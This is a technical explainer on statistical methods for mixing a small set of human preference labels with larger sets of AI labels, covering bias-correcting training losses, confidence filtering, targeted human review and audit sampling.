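The SDXL result on FiFA-5K is the best evidence for the method. Adding AI labels with DeDPO improved the score almost as much as adding 3,750 human labels. Across 15 test runs with different random seeds, the standard deviation of DeDPO's score was about 0.01, so the gain of 0.26 over the human labels alone is unlikely to be chance. However, if the runs repeated only image generation and not training, the true uncertainty is larger.

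On HPDv2, using four times as many human labels hardly changed the score, so there was little room for improvement. Naive mixing did slightly better than DeDPO there for SD1.5.

CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, agreed with people on only about half of the pairs, no better than chance. Its labels should add almost no information, so a good correction should do about as well with them as with the human labels alone. In three of the four settings, DeDPO with CLIP labels did score within 0.04 of the human-only baseline. For SD1.5 on FiFA-5K, however, it scored 21.90 against the baseline's 21.76, almost the same as with the much better Qwen labels. That gain is very unlikely to come from information in the labels. Training on more images, or with larger targets, may have helped regardless of label quality, which would also account for part of the gain with Qwen labels in that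 setting.

Pham and colleagues also kept the human labels fixed at about 1,250 and increased the number of AI labels. For SD1.5, DeDPO's score was 21.91 with 3,750 AI labels, 21.96 with about 38,000 and 21.89 with about 98,000. This fits the limit on the gain derived for win rates. This short training run also did not fail with a correction factor of about 80, which is reassuring.

However, the scores may be insensitive to more data. In another test, the researchers increased the dataset from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs and kept the share of human labels at a quarter. DeDPO's score fell from 21.91 to 21.87 even though it had 20 times as many human labels. The researchers suggest that the additional pairs were noisier, because FiFA-5K is a selection of high-quality comparisons. If that many more human labels do not raise the score, it is a poor guide to how many human labels the AI labels can replace.

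Gemini 2.5 Flash chose DeDPO's images over those from the model trained on 5,000 human labels in about 57% of comparisons, and chose the other model's in 27–31%. No people judged the final images. The large gap is surprising because the two models had almost identical PickScores. Pham and colleagues found that their AI labeller gave more weight than people did to whether an image followed the prompt, and less to realism. Gemini may do the same, in which case its choices could favour some of the bias that DeDPO is supposed to remove.

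To compare systematic and random errors, the researchers replaced the Qwen labels with human labels, 20% of them flipped at random. For SD1.5 on FiFA-5K, DeDPO's score fell from 21.91 to 21.72, slightly below the 21.76 for human labels alone. Naive mixing also fell, from 21.71 to 21.49. In this case, Qwen's systematic errors did less harm than random flips, even though both sets of labels had the same rate of agreement with the human labels.

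### When naive mixing does harm

In the image experiments, whether naive mixing did worse than training on human labels alone depended on which model supplied the AI labels and how many were used. Adding CLIP's labels lowered the PickScore in all four settings, by 0.03 to 0.30. Adding Qwen's labels lowered it in one setting and raised it in three. For SD1.5 on FiFA-5K, training on human labels alone scored 21.76, while naive mixing scored 21.82 with about 8,800 Qwen labels and 21.69 with about 98,000.

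A moderately accurate labeller can therefore be useful without a correction, particularly when human labels are too few to train on alone. Training the labeller on those human labels first can also help. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes work by Tao and Li, who fine-tuned a weak language model on a small set of human labels, used it to label a larger dataset, and trained a stronger model on that dataset with DPO. The stronger model sometimes matched or surpassed one trained on human labels. Any bias left in the weak model after fine-tuning would still pass into the stronger model.

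## Accepting some bias to reduce variance

In one of the image experiments, naive mixing did slightly better than DeDPO's correction, even though it kept most of the AI labels' bias. This can happen because removing the bias adds noise. When human labels are scarce, a developer may get a better model by accepting some bias and relying more on the plentiful AI labels.

### The floor under an unbiased correction

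Training changes a model in small steps. Each step uses the gradient of the loss, a list of numbers that shows how the loss responds to each of the model's parameters. The developer estimates the gradient from a batch of comparisons. Suppose each batch has n comparisons with both labels and N others with only AI labels. This gives three average gradients:

- H, from the human labels
- Aₙ, from the AI labels on the same n comparisons
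- A_N, from the AI labels on the other N comparisons

PP-SSL, which Shoham and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines them as H + λ(A_N − Aₙ). It applies PPI++ to a gradient and adjusts λ during training to keep the variance low. Like PPI++, it is unbiased for any λ chosen before the batch is drawn.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that its variance has a floor. Let σ² be the variance of the gradient from one human-labelled comparison. Let S be the part of σ² that remains after using the correlation ρ between the human and AI gradients, so S = σ²(1 − ρ²). With the best λ, the variance is

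S/n + (σ² − S)/(n + N).

More AI labels reduce only the second term, so the variance cannot fall below S/n. This is the same limit as for win rates.

Frankel and colleagues describe a similar error floor in PPI-SVRG, which Ao and colleagues published in 2026. SVRG is an older training method that reduces noise by comparing each small batch's gradient with a more precise gradient from an earlier version of the model. PPI-SVRG also uses the gradient from the AI labels as a reference, so the uncertainty in the AI's predictions limits how far the method can reduce error.

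### How much bias to accept

ABC-Align gives the human gradient its own weight, a, instead of fixing it at 1:

gradient = aH + bA_N + (1 − a − b)Aₙ.

On average, H equals the true gradient, while Aₙ and A_N both equal the true gradient plus the AI labels' bias B. The weights on Aₙ and A_N sum to 1 − a, so the combined gradient has bias (1 − a)B, and b affects only its variance.

With unlimited AI labels and the best b, the formula becomes a weighted average of two estimates. The best unbiased correction gets weight a, and the uncorrected AI gradient gets weight 1 − a. The expected squared error is

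(1 − a)²B² + a²S/n,

where B now stands for the size of the bias. The error is smallest when

a* = B² / (B² + S/n),

and its value there is a* × S/n. If the AI labels have no bias, a* is 0 and the developer should use them alone. As the bias grows, a* approaches 1 and the method becomes an unbiased correction.

The table uses S/n = 0.01, so the unbiased correction has an error of 0.01 in every row.

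| Bias B | Best weight a* | Error if B is known | Error if B is estimated from the same human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.012 |

If B is known, accepting some bias never increases the error, and the reduction is large when B is small. In the win-rate example with 200 human labels, the AI's bias was 7.5 points and the standard error of PPI++ was 3.0 points. The best a is about 0.87, which lowers the typical error only slightly, to 2.7 points. It also leaves a bias of one point, which a confidence interval based on the variance alone would not account for.

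### Estimating the bias from the same labels

In practice, the developer has to estimate B by comparing the AI's gradient with the corrected one. The standard error of this comparison is √(S/n), or 0.1 in the table. The largest gains require a bias well below 0.1, but with these human labels the developer cannot distinguish such a bias from zero or from 0.2.

The table's last column shows the error when the square of the measured difference replaces B² in the formula. It is calculated for a single quantity with normally distributed errors and is not a result from *ABC-Align*. At B = 0.02, the error is about half that of the unbiased correction, whereas using the true B² would reduce it to a twenty-fifth. Once B exceeds about 0.15, the method does worse than the unbiased correction. The extra error from measuring B can be smaller for a whole gradient, because one value of *a* is used for many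 parameters and the measurement errors partly average out across them.

When ABC-Align trains on a fixed dataset, it uses a controller instead of calculating a* directly. The controller starts with human labels alone (a = 1, b = 0) and adjusts both weights after each step to reduce an estimate of the squared error. PP-SSL chooses λ by making the squared length of the combined gradient small, but this would not work for a. For example, AI labels with random flips produce shorter gradients, so the controller would give them more weight for that reason alone. Frankel and colleagues therefore subtract a correction term. They split the human-labelled batch in half and multiply the human gradient from one half by the human–AI difference from the other. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it does not bias the estimate.

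The researchers prove that, over T steps, the controller's total squared error exceeds that of the best fixed pair of weights by at most a constant times √T. The upper limit on the average excess per step therefore halves when training is four times as long. This regret guarantee does not compare the controller with the best weights at each step, which may change during training. It assumes fresh random batches and bounded gradients. In the experiments, they smoothed the correction term over time, which adds an error that the guarantee does not cover.

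The guarantee also applies to the error of each step, not the error of the trained model. Noise from successive batches largely averages out over training, but the bias does not. Suppose each batch has 16 human labels, S/n is 0.01 and B is 0.1. The best weight for a single step is 0.5, which leaves a squared bias of 0.0025. If the developer has 3,900 human labels, an unbiased correction that uses them all has a variance of only 0.00004. A developer who chooses the weight separately for each batch can therefore accept far more bias than the whole human sample justifies.

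Frankel and colleagues acknowledge that the bias can keep training from reaching the best model. They propose keeping a running average of the difference between the AI and human gradients and subtracting the part of it that a does not remove. Under further assumptions, this removes the bias in the long run, but it requires storing one extra number per model parameter. They report no experiments with this correction.

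### How well ABC-Align worked

The researchers first simulated preferences with 20 features, 50 human labels and 5,000 AI labels. When the AI labels were accurate, ABC-Align did about as well as training on AI labels alone and better than PP-SSL. ABC-Align's accuracy fell gradually as they increased the AI labeller's bias. However, the simulation never included a poor labeller, because even at the largest bias the labeller's scoring rule would agree with the true preference on about 93% of pairs.

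For reward models, they trained only the final scoring layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The training data was about 78,000 comparisons from the Skywork preference dataset, of which 1%, 5% or 10% kept their original labels as the human labels. In most tests, the AI labels were the original labels with 5%, 10% or 20% flipped at random. ABC-Align did best in all nine combinations of human-label share and flip rate. With about 780 human labels and 20% flips, it predicted 77% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for human labels alone.

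Randomly flipped labels are an easy test for a method that accepts bias. At the start of training, flipping 10% of the labels shrinks the average gradient by 20% but doesn't change its direction. The optimisers in these experiments adjust the step size for the size of recent gradients, so they largely undo this kind of bias.

A more realistic test used other reward models as AI labellers, with about 3,900 human labels. The table gives accuracy on held-out preferences.

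| AI labeller | Agreement with the dataset's labels | Human labels alone | Naive mixing | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

These are the best results for ABC-Align, but the last row raises doubts about their cause. Labels from an untrained scoring layer should add almost no information, and PP-SSL gained nothing from them, yet ABC-Align gained 5 points over human labels alone. Perhaps these labels kept the model from overfitting to the human labels, in which case a standard method for preventing overfitting might give the same gain. The 74% labeller also helped ABC-Align more than the 82% labeller did, so better labels did not always produce larger gains.

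The researchers then used DPO to train all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, flipping 10% of the labels outside the "human" sample. UltraFeedback's original labels come from an AI model, so this test contains no human labels.

| Share of original labels | Original labels alone | Naive mixing | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 2,900) | 64% | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| 30% (about 17,400) | 68% | 70% | 72% | 75% |

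ABC-Align did better with 5% of the original labels than training on 30% of them alone. Its lead over PP-SSL is less certain because, with 2,000 test comparisons, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 2 points.

Naive mixing did surprisingly badly. In the previous section's table of flip rates, 1.6 labels with 10% flips are worth about one clean label. At that rate, the roughly 55,000 noisy labels in the 5% test would be worth about 34,000 clean ones, yet naive mixing did slightly worse than training on 17,400 original labels. Something other than label quality, such as the shared learning rate, may have hurt its results and made ABC-Align's lead look larger.

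The last experiment used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning for tasks such as mathematics. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. An automatic checker replaced the human labels, and a reward model scored the answers to the remaining questions. ABC-Align solved 72.1% of the test problems when 5% of questions were checked and 75.2% when 30% were checked. PP-SSL scored 1.5–2 points lower.

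The model's answers change as it learns, so for GRPO the researchers estimated B and S from each new batch and put them directly into the formula for a*. The regret guarantee does not cover this version. The same batch determines both the weights and the gradients, so their errors are correlated.

### Giving AI labels a fixed lower weight

A much simpler method is to train on both sets of labels and give the AI labels a lower weight. This sets b = 1 − a, which removes Aₙ. Naive mixing is the special case a = n/(n + N), where the weight depends only on the two sample sizes, however biased the AI labels are.

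With many AI labels, the best fixed weight follows the same formula as before, with σ² in place of S:

a = B² / (B² + σ²/n).

If ρ² is 0.31, as in the earlier win-rate example, and S/n is 0.01, then σ²/n is 0.0145. At B = 0.02, fixed down-weighting has an error of 0.0004, the same as ABC-Align with B known. At B = 0.1 its error is 0.006, against 0.005 for ABC-Align, and at B = 0.3 it is 0.012 against 0.009. Fixed down-weighting provides almost all of the benefit when the bias is small. Its error is higher when the bias is large because it does not use AI labels on the human-labelled comparisons to reduce noise.

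Frankel and colleagues tested fixed weights with 5% human labels and 10% flips. The best weighting gave the human labels a total weight of about 0.2, so each counted almost five times as much as an AI label. It reached 69% accuracy, compared with 68% for the online controller. PP-SSL reached 67% with its best fixed λ but only 64% with online tuning.

These figures are inconsistent with the main results, where ABC-Align reached 77% with fewer human labels and more flips, so the set-ups probably differed. Within this test, a well-chosen constant weight did as well as the controller. But to find that weight, the developer has to train models with several different weights and compare them on separate human labels. The controller avoids those extra training runs.

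### Keeping only confident labels

Another option is to discard AI labels with low stated confidence. The remaining labels usually agree with people more often, but they can be more biased.

The earlier labeller adds 2 points to the score of the longer response. Suppose people prefer the longer response with probability 0.80 in half of the comparisons and 0.20 in the other half. The labeller picks it with probability 0.97 in the first half and 0.65 in the second. Keeping only labels with at least 90% confidence removes almost all of the second half, so the model trains on almost no comparisons in which people usually prefer the shorter response. Agreement with people rises from 60% to 78%, but the labels now favour the longer response 97% of the time instead of 81%.

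The same idea can work without a separate AI labeller. In self-training, a model learns from a few human labels, labels more data itself, and trains on those labels. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses self-training to learn individual users' preferences from a few dozen comparisons each. Its reward model scores a large pool of single responses, and isotonic regression on each user's labelled comparisons converts each score into a probability that the user would prefer the response. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the method labels responses above 0.8 as good and those below 0.2 as bad, and discards the rest. It then trains a new model on both sets of labels and repeats the process.

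Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so applying one threshold to different prompts can mislabel responses. For example, a model could score the better and worse responses to one prompt 101 and 100, and those to another prompt 1 and 0. Both orderings are right, but any threshold between 1 and 100 labels both responses to the first prompt as good and both responses to the second as bad. PerSPL addresses this by penalising the squared average of the two scores in each labelled pair, which pulls that average towards zero.

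Self-training helped only with this adjustment. On two datasets, with two settings each, adding the model's own labels raised accuracy by 0.5–1.8 points for users in the training data. Without the adjustment, adding them lowered accuracy by 2.9–6.5 points.

In tests with real Chatbot Arena users and 25 labelled comparisons per user, PerSPL reached 83.0% and the best earlier method reached 81.3%. The standard deviations across five runs were 2–3 points, which is larger than that difference, but Xu and colleagues found a clear overall improvement when they compared matched runs.

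PerSPL fits its probabilities to the same comparisons that trained the reward model, so the probabilities are likely to be too confident. If the model scores all of a user's preferred responses above all the rejected ones, isotonic regression assigns those responses probabilities of only 0 and 1. Almost nothing in the pool would then fall below the confidence threshold. Sample splitting would avoid this, but a user with 25 comparisons has few to hold out.

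Semi-supervised preference optimization (SSPO) also labels single responses but discards none. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, score each response by the average log-probability the model gives its tokens. They estimate the distribution of these scores among preferred and rejected responses in the human-labelled pairs, then choose the threshold that should misclassify the fewest responses. Training starts with human labels alone, and the weights gradually move towards those of naive mixing.

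They prove that a threshold separating all the preferred responses from all the rejected ones exists with high probability, but the proof assumes a large gap between the two groups' average scores. For 600 pairs and a 95% guarantee, the gap must be about nine standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed and order 70% of pairs correctly, the gap is less than one standard deviation.

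Lee, Lim and colleagues report that SSPO with 1% of UltraFeedback, about 600 comparisons, consistently beat strong baselines trained on 10%. The added responses came from data meant for supervised fine-tuning, so they probably included many good examples to imitate. Part of the gain could come from imitating them, even if the threshold separated good responses from bad ones poorly.

### How confident errors reinforce themselves

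Self-training can strengthen a model's mistakes because it rounds the model's own probabilities. For a comparison with margin m and target z, the gradient of the loss with respect to m is σ(m) − z. If the target is the model's own probability σ(m), the gradient is zero and the comparison has no effect on the model. Rounding the target to 0 or 1 pushes the margin further from zero, whether or not its sign was right.

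Suppose people prefer the longer response 40% of the time in some type of comparison, but the model gives it a probability of 0.85. The model labels all such comparisons in favour of the longer response. If human labels make up 5% of the training weight, the average target is

0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.97.

The next model is even more confident, so it produces the same labels again. If the first model had given the longer response a probability of 0.15, the target would have been 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. The same human labels therefore lead to a target of 97% or 2%, depending on which response the first model favored.

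A confidence threshold can break this cycle if human labels have enough weight. With 70% of the weight on human labels, the average target in the first case is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58. This is still wrongly above one half, but it is below a threshold of 0.8, so the next round discards the model's own labels for these comparisons. The human labels can then bring the probability back to 0.40. In this example, human labels need more than a third of the weight to bring the target below the threshold. PerSPL gives them 60–80% in its main experiments.

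This recovery also requires human labels on the type of comparison where the model is wrong. Without them, nothing brings the model's probability back below the threshold. A separate AI labeller also passes on its errors, but those errors do not grow from round to round unless the developer retrains it on its own labels.

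## Choosing which comparisons people label

A human label is most useful on a comparison that the AI labeller got wrong. Suppose a developer has 10,000 AI labels, of which 2,000 are wrong, and can pay people to check 1,000. A random 1,000 will contain about 200 errors, and correcting them leaves about 1,800 wrong labels, or 18% of the total. If the developer can find 1,000 labels of which 60% are wrong, checking those corrects 600 errors and leaves 14% wrong. If all 1,000 checked labels were wrong, correcting them would leave 10% wrong.

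These figures are based on the assumption that every human label is correct, but on contested comparisons a single person's label can make the data worse. Suppose people split 60 to 40 and the AI picked the more popular response. Replacing its label with one person's lowers expected agreement with other people from 60% to 52%. If people split 95 to 5 and the AI picked the unpopular response, one human label raises expected agreement from 5% to about 91%. A good selection method therefore has to find comparisons the AI clearly got wrong, not just difficult ones.

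### RLTHF: labels that a reward model cannot fit

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for errors with a reward model. Their method, reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, works in rounds:

1. GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini labels every comparison, using a short description of the task.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels. For each comparison, the margin is the score of the response the AI chose minus the score of the other response.
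3. The developer sorts the comparisons by margin. A large positive margin means that the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data. A negative one means that the reward model prefers the other response, even though it trained on this label.
4. The method reverses the labels with the most negative margins without asking anyone. People label the comparisons that come next in the order.
5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with higher margins. The process then starts again from the new margins.

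The researchers ran these rounds on a random quarter of each dataset. In each round, people labelled 4% of that quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset for DPO training. The table gives results with GPT-4o as the AI labeller. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts.

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
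|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in the dataset | 161,000 | 93,000 |
| Human labels used | 6% (about 9,700) | 7% (about 6,500) |
| Accuracy, AI labels alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy, RLTHF | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| DPO win rate, AI labels alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| DPO win rate, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| DPO win rate, RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| DPO win rate, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

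The win rates are against the model before preference training, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Each has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so RLTHF's lead over the full set of human labels is small but may be real.

Most of the 15-point gain in accuracy must come from the reward model applying the corrections to similar comparisons. Even if every one of the 9,700 human checks had found an error, fixing those labels alone would have raised the share of correct labels by only 6 points.

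Xu and colleagues used altered labels from the existing datasets as the human labels throughout their experiments, instead of collecting new ones. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that conflicted with the model's prediction, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They argue that public datasets contain many mistakes, and that these would cluster among the comparisons their method selects. DPO on the altered labels did give a higher win rate than DPO on the originals, 55.7% against 51.0% on HH-RLHF.

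Even so, the alteration makes the results hard to apply to a new project. It required every human label in the dataset, and it made the labels consistent with one model's scores, which removed most of the disagreement among people. If a developer buys new labels for 6% of a dataset, those labels will contain that disagreement, especially on the difficult comparisons that RLTHF selects, so an accuracy near 90% would be unlikely.

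The experiments also leave the value of selection uncertain. On HH-RLHF, RLTHF raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as the same number of human labels on randomly chosen comparisons, which implies that the random labels added only about one point. But RLTHF also repeats human labels and drops doubtful AI labels, and the random baseline apparently did neither. In a test with GPT-4o mini, five rounds of RLTHF raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the repetition and filtering, the same number of selected human labels raised it to only 75.8%, so selection alone helped about as little as random labelling. A fair comparison would apply the same repetition and filtering to the random labels.

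### Skywork-Reward-V2: human labels as a guide for AI labellers

Skywork AI used human labels on a much larger scale to build the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It started with 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million for training.

The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about one million comparisons. People verified some of the labels under a strict protocol, and AI models labelled the other comparisons. The developers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. They then searched the unverified data for comparisons similar to those in the test, retrieving more where the reward model did worse. If the reward model gave the human choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight similar comparisons. Above 0.5, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is three when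 p is 0.7 and one when p is 0.95.

Several AI models labelled the retrieved comparisons. Their prompts included similar comparisons with human labels, so each human label could influence many AI labels. Human effort mainly showed where the reward model failed and gave the AI labellers examples to follow.

The second stage used no people. The developers kept a comparison if the best reward model agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, AI models labelled it again with human-labelled examples in the prompt. Another filter used a reward model trained only on human-verified labels. This filter kept a comparison if both that model and either the AI judges or the best reward model agreed with the existing label. About five million comparisons passed without any new labelling.

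The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the study, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding comparisons from the 14 million that had been discarded, with their labels reversed, raised the average to 88.6. In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve on the initial model, while 290,000 curated ones were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

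In ablations of one round, filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points when people did the filtering. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over unguided AI labelling. This last test used a random sample of new comparisons, so it measures the value of the examples in the prompt but not of searching for the reward model's failures.

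The way people labelled also mattered. A separate test started from a reward model that scored 71.0:

| What annotators had | Score after training on their labels |
|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also an AI-written description of the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full protocol | 74.2 |

The gain of 0.4 in the top row could be chance, because the sets of comparisons used in the three tests already differed by up to 0.6 points. Much of the benefit of "human" labels in this project came from research with tools. Such research helps on benchmarks that reward factual accuracy and working code, but the result is weaker evidence about matters of taste. An annotator who relies on an AI assistant for this research may also repeat the AI labeller's mistakes.

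### ACT: asking a second model to find errors

*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Annotation with Critical Thinking (ACT), in which one AI model labels the data and another estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People then check the labels rated most likely to be wrong. The researchers tested ACT on images, short texts and questions about medical scans, not on preference labels.

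A critic from a different model family usually found the labeller's errors more efficiently than the labeller did when it checked its own work. Writing out their reasoning helped critics more consistently than it helped labellers. The researchers recommend testing several models on a small human-labelled sample, then using the most accurate as the labeller and the second most accurate as the critic.

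In the main experiments, GPT-4o filled both roles. The number of human checks equalled the number of GPT-4o's errors, which was 10–34% of each dataset. A model trained on the repaired data came within 2 percentage points of one trained entirely on human labels in five of the six tasks, and within 3.3 points in the other. Training on GPT-4o's labels alone left gaps of 3–10 points.

These tasks have established answers, such as the model of a car in a photograph, so a critic can recognise a mistake from the item itself. A critic has less information for judging which of two good responses people would prefer.

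### What the selection signals miss

All the signals that a developer can use to find likely errors are indirect:

| Signal | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low stated confidence | Comparisons the labeller finds difficult | Errors it makes confidently |
| Disagreement among AI labellers | Errors specific to one labeller | Errors they all make |
| Low reward margin | Labels that conflict with the pattern in the data | Errors that form part of the pattern |
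| A second model's criticism | Errors the critic can recognise | Errors the critic would also make |

The labeller described earlier adds 2 points to the score of the longer response. When 88% of people prefer the shorter response, it gives each response a probability of 0.50. When 65% of people prefer the shorter response, it favours the wrong one, giving the longer response a probability of 0.80. People who checked the least confident labels would find the first kind of comparison but miss the second.

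Adding AI labellers helps only with the errors they don't share. Suppose each of three labellers is wrong on 2,000 of 10,000 comparisons. On 1,000 of these, all three make the same mistake, and their other errors are independent. They will disagree on about 2,670 comparisons. If people label all of those, they will correct about 990 of each labeller's errors but see none of the 1,000 shared ones.

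A reward margin has the same weakness, because the reward model learned from the AI labels. If those labels consistently favour longer responses, the reward model will too, and the biased labels will have large positive margins. The occasional correct label in favour of a short response may have a negative margin, and RLTHF could reverse it without a person checking it. Reward margins are best at finding random errors, which were less harmful in the earlier examples. Skywork's second stage has a similar problem, because it keeps an existing label whenever the reward model agrees with it, even if both have the same bias.

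### Why a selected sample cannot measure bias

Selection also conflicts with the methods that correct a win rate or a training loss, because those methods need a random sample. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 10,000 AI labels are wrong. If a signal flags 1,000 labels and 600 of those are wrong, the other 9,000 contain 1,400 errors. A developer who labels only the flagged comparisons and treats them as typical would estimate an error rate of 60% instead of 20%.

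The flagged errors can also differ from the others in direction. Suppose the 600 flagged errors favour longer and shorter responses equally, but all 1,400 others favour longer ones. The AI labeller then picks the longer response 14 percentage points too often. But its errors cancel in the flagged sample, so the estimated bias is zero. PPI with these human labels would leave the whole bias in place and give a narrow confidence interval around the wrong answer.

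### Weighting by the chance of selection

In survey statistics, Horvitz and Thompson showed in 1952 that a sample can favour some items and still give an unbiased estimate, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance π of being selected. Each selected item is then weighted by 1/π because it represents that many similar items.

Suppose the developer samples the flagged comparisons with π = 0.50 and the others with π = 0.056, and so collects about 500 human labels from each group. The flagged sample contains about 300 errors, each with a weight of 2. The other sample contains about 78 errors, each with a weight of 18. The estimated total is

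300 × 2 + 78 × 18 ≈ 2,000,

which is correct. An unweighted average over the 1,000 human labels would give an error rate of 38%. The weights also recover the bias towards length, because the flagged errors cancel and the others give 78 × 18 / 10,000 = 14 points.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this weighting with AI predictions. Their estimate is an average over all N comparisons, in which each comparison contributes

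- Ẑ if it has only an AI label
- Ẑ + (Z − Ẑ)/π if it also has a human label.

When π is the same for every comparison, this is PPI. In general, the variance is

(1/N) × [Var(Z) + average of (Z − Ẑ)² × (1/π − 1)].

For a fixed number of human labels, the variance is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected value of (Z − Ẑ)². When both labels are 0 or 1, that expected value is the probability that a person would disagree with the AI. The table applies the formula to the example, with 1,000 human labels and people evenly split between the two responses.

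| How the developer chooses 1,000 comparisons | π, flagged | π, others | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the AI labels | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.58 |
| At random, with PPI | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.43 |
| Half from the flagged group | 0.50 | 0.056 | 1.64 |
| With the best π | 0.18 | 0.091 | 1.39 |

The best plan for repairing labels takes all 1,000 human labels from the flagged group, while the best plan for measuring bias takes only about 180 from it. For measurement, taking half the labels from the flagged group is worse than ignoring the AI labels altogether. Even the best π improves only slightly on uniform sampling, because the best sampling rates for groups with error rates of 60% and 16% differ only by a factor of two.

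Choosing what people label helps more when the AI is almost never wrong on a large part of the data. Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80% fewer labels in some experiments than with collected labels alone. Their data came from opinion surveys, the census and protein research, and the reduction came from using the AI's predictions as well as from choosing what to label. Preference labels leave less room for such a reduction because people disagree about them more often.

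### The danger of a very small π

The variance formula contains 1/π, so a comparison with a tiny chance of selection can dominate the result. Suppose an AI labeller is almost certain about 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons, so the developer sets π to 0.001 for them. If 100 of those labels are wrong, all in the same direction, they bias the win rate by 1 point. On average, the sample will include one comparison from this group. About nine times in ten, it will include none of the errors, and the bias will remain. About one time in ten, it will include an error with a weight of 1,000, which moves the estimate by 10 points. The estimate is correct on average over repeated samples, but almost any single sample will give a wrong one.

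Zrnic and Candès reduce this risk by averaging π with the uniform rate. With an even split and a uniform rate of 0.10, no comparison has a π below 0.05, so no human label counts more than 20 times. They use an even split by default when labels arrive one at a time, and choose the split from older labelled data when they have it. The sampling rule can also change as labels arrive, as long as it uses only past labels. The developer has to record each comparison's π when choosing whether people will label it.

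In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use data to choose the mix. They estimate how the AI's error varies, then look for the mix with the lowest variance, allowing for errors in those estimates. When the estimates are poor, this moves the sample closer to uniform. On three text-labelling tasks, they first set π in proportion to 1 − C, where C is GPT-4o's stated confidence. GPT-4o was often overconfident, and this rule frequently gave wider intervals than uniform sampling. The robust version was almost never worse than either the confidence rule or uniform sampling. Its guarantee holds only in large samples, and its results depend on how much error the developer allows for.

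The same weights can be even more harmful in training. In DeDPO, a π of 0.01 would multiply the difference between the human label and the AI probability by 100, worsening the earlier problem of a loss with no lower bound. In ACT, Lin and colleagues used a similar loss, with π set in proportion to the estimated error and weights of 1/π, and accuracy on a dataset of car photographs was 11.5%. Training on the same kind of repaired data with an ordinary loss gave 85.9%, and training on GPT-4o's labels alone gave 83.7%.

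They avoided the problem by setting π to 1 for the most suspicious labels and 0 for the rest, which gave 86.0%. This is simple error repair, and it gives up the guarantee of an unbiased loss because people never correct labels with a π of 0. Under this rule, the paper's bound on the difference from a model trained on correct labels becomes zero even if the critic misses every error, so it cannot be valid here.

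### Keeping a random audit sample

A developer who wants to correct AI labels and measure their bias can split the human labels between the two tasks. One part is a random audit sample, drawn from all the comparisons before any selection and kept out of training. The rest goes to the comparisons whose AI labels are most likely to be wrong.

In the example, the developer might use 300 labels for the audit and 700 for repair. If 60% of the selected labels are wrong, people correct 420 errors, and about 16% of the training labels remain wrong, compared with 14% if all 1,000 labels went to repair. But the audit measures the AI labeller's error rate to within about 4.5 points. The developer can also use it to compute a PPI estimate, check whether the selected labels contain more errors than average, and test the final reward model on comparisons chosen without using any signal.

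The main reason for the audit is that it can reveal errors nobody thought to look for. Arawjo gives the example of a student who compares two system prompts, one of which asks for plain writing. The AI judge gives longer responses higher scores, so it underrates plain writing, which is shorter. The student draws 15 responses at random from each condition and scores them without knowing which prompt produced them. PPI can then correct the comparison, even though the student never identifies length as the cause. A search for low-confidence scores would miss this error if the judge favored long responses with high confidence.

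The developer also has to continue the audit for as long as they rely on its results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies rankings in which the method chooses which pairs of models people compare next. It proves that reliable inference requires continued human sampling unless the AI judge is perfect. A better judge lowers the minimum sampling rate needed for the same precision.

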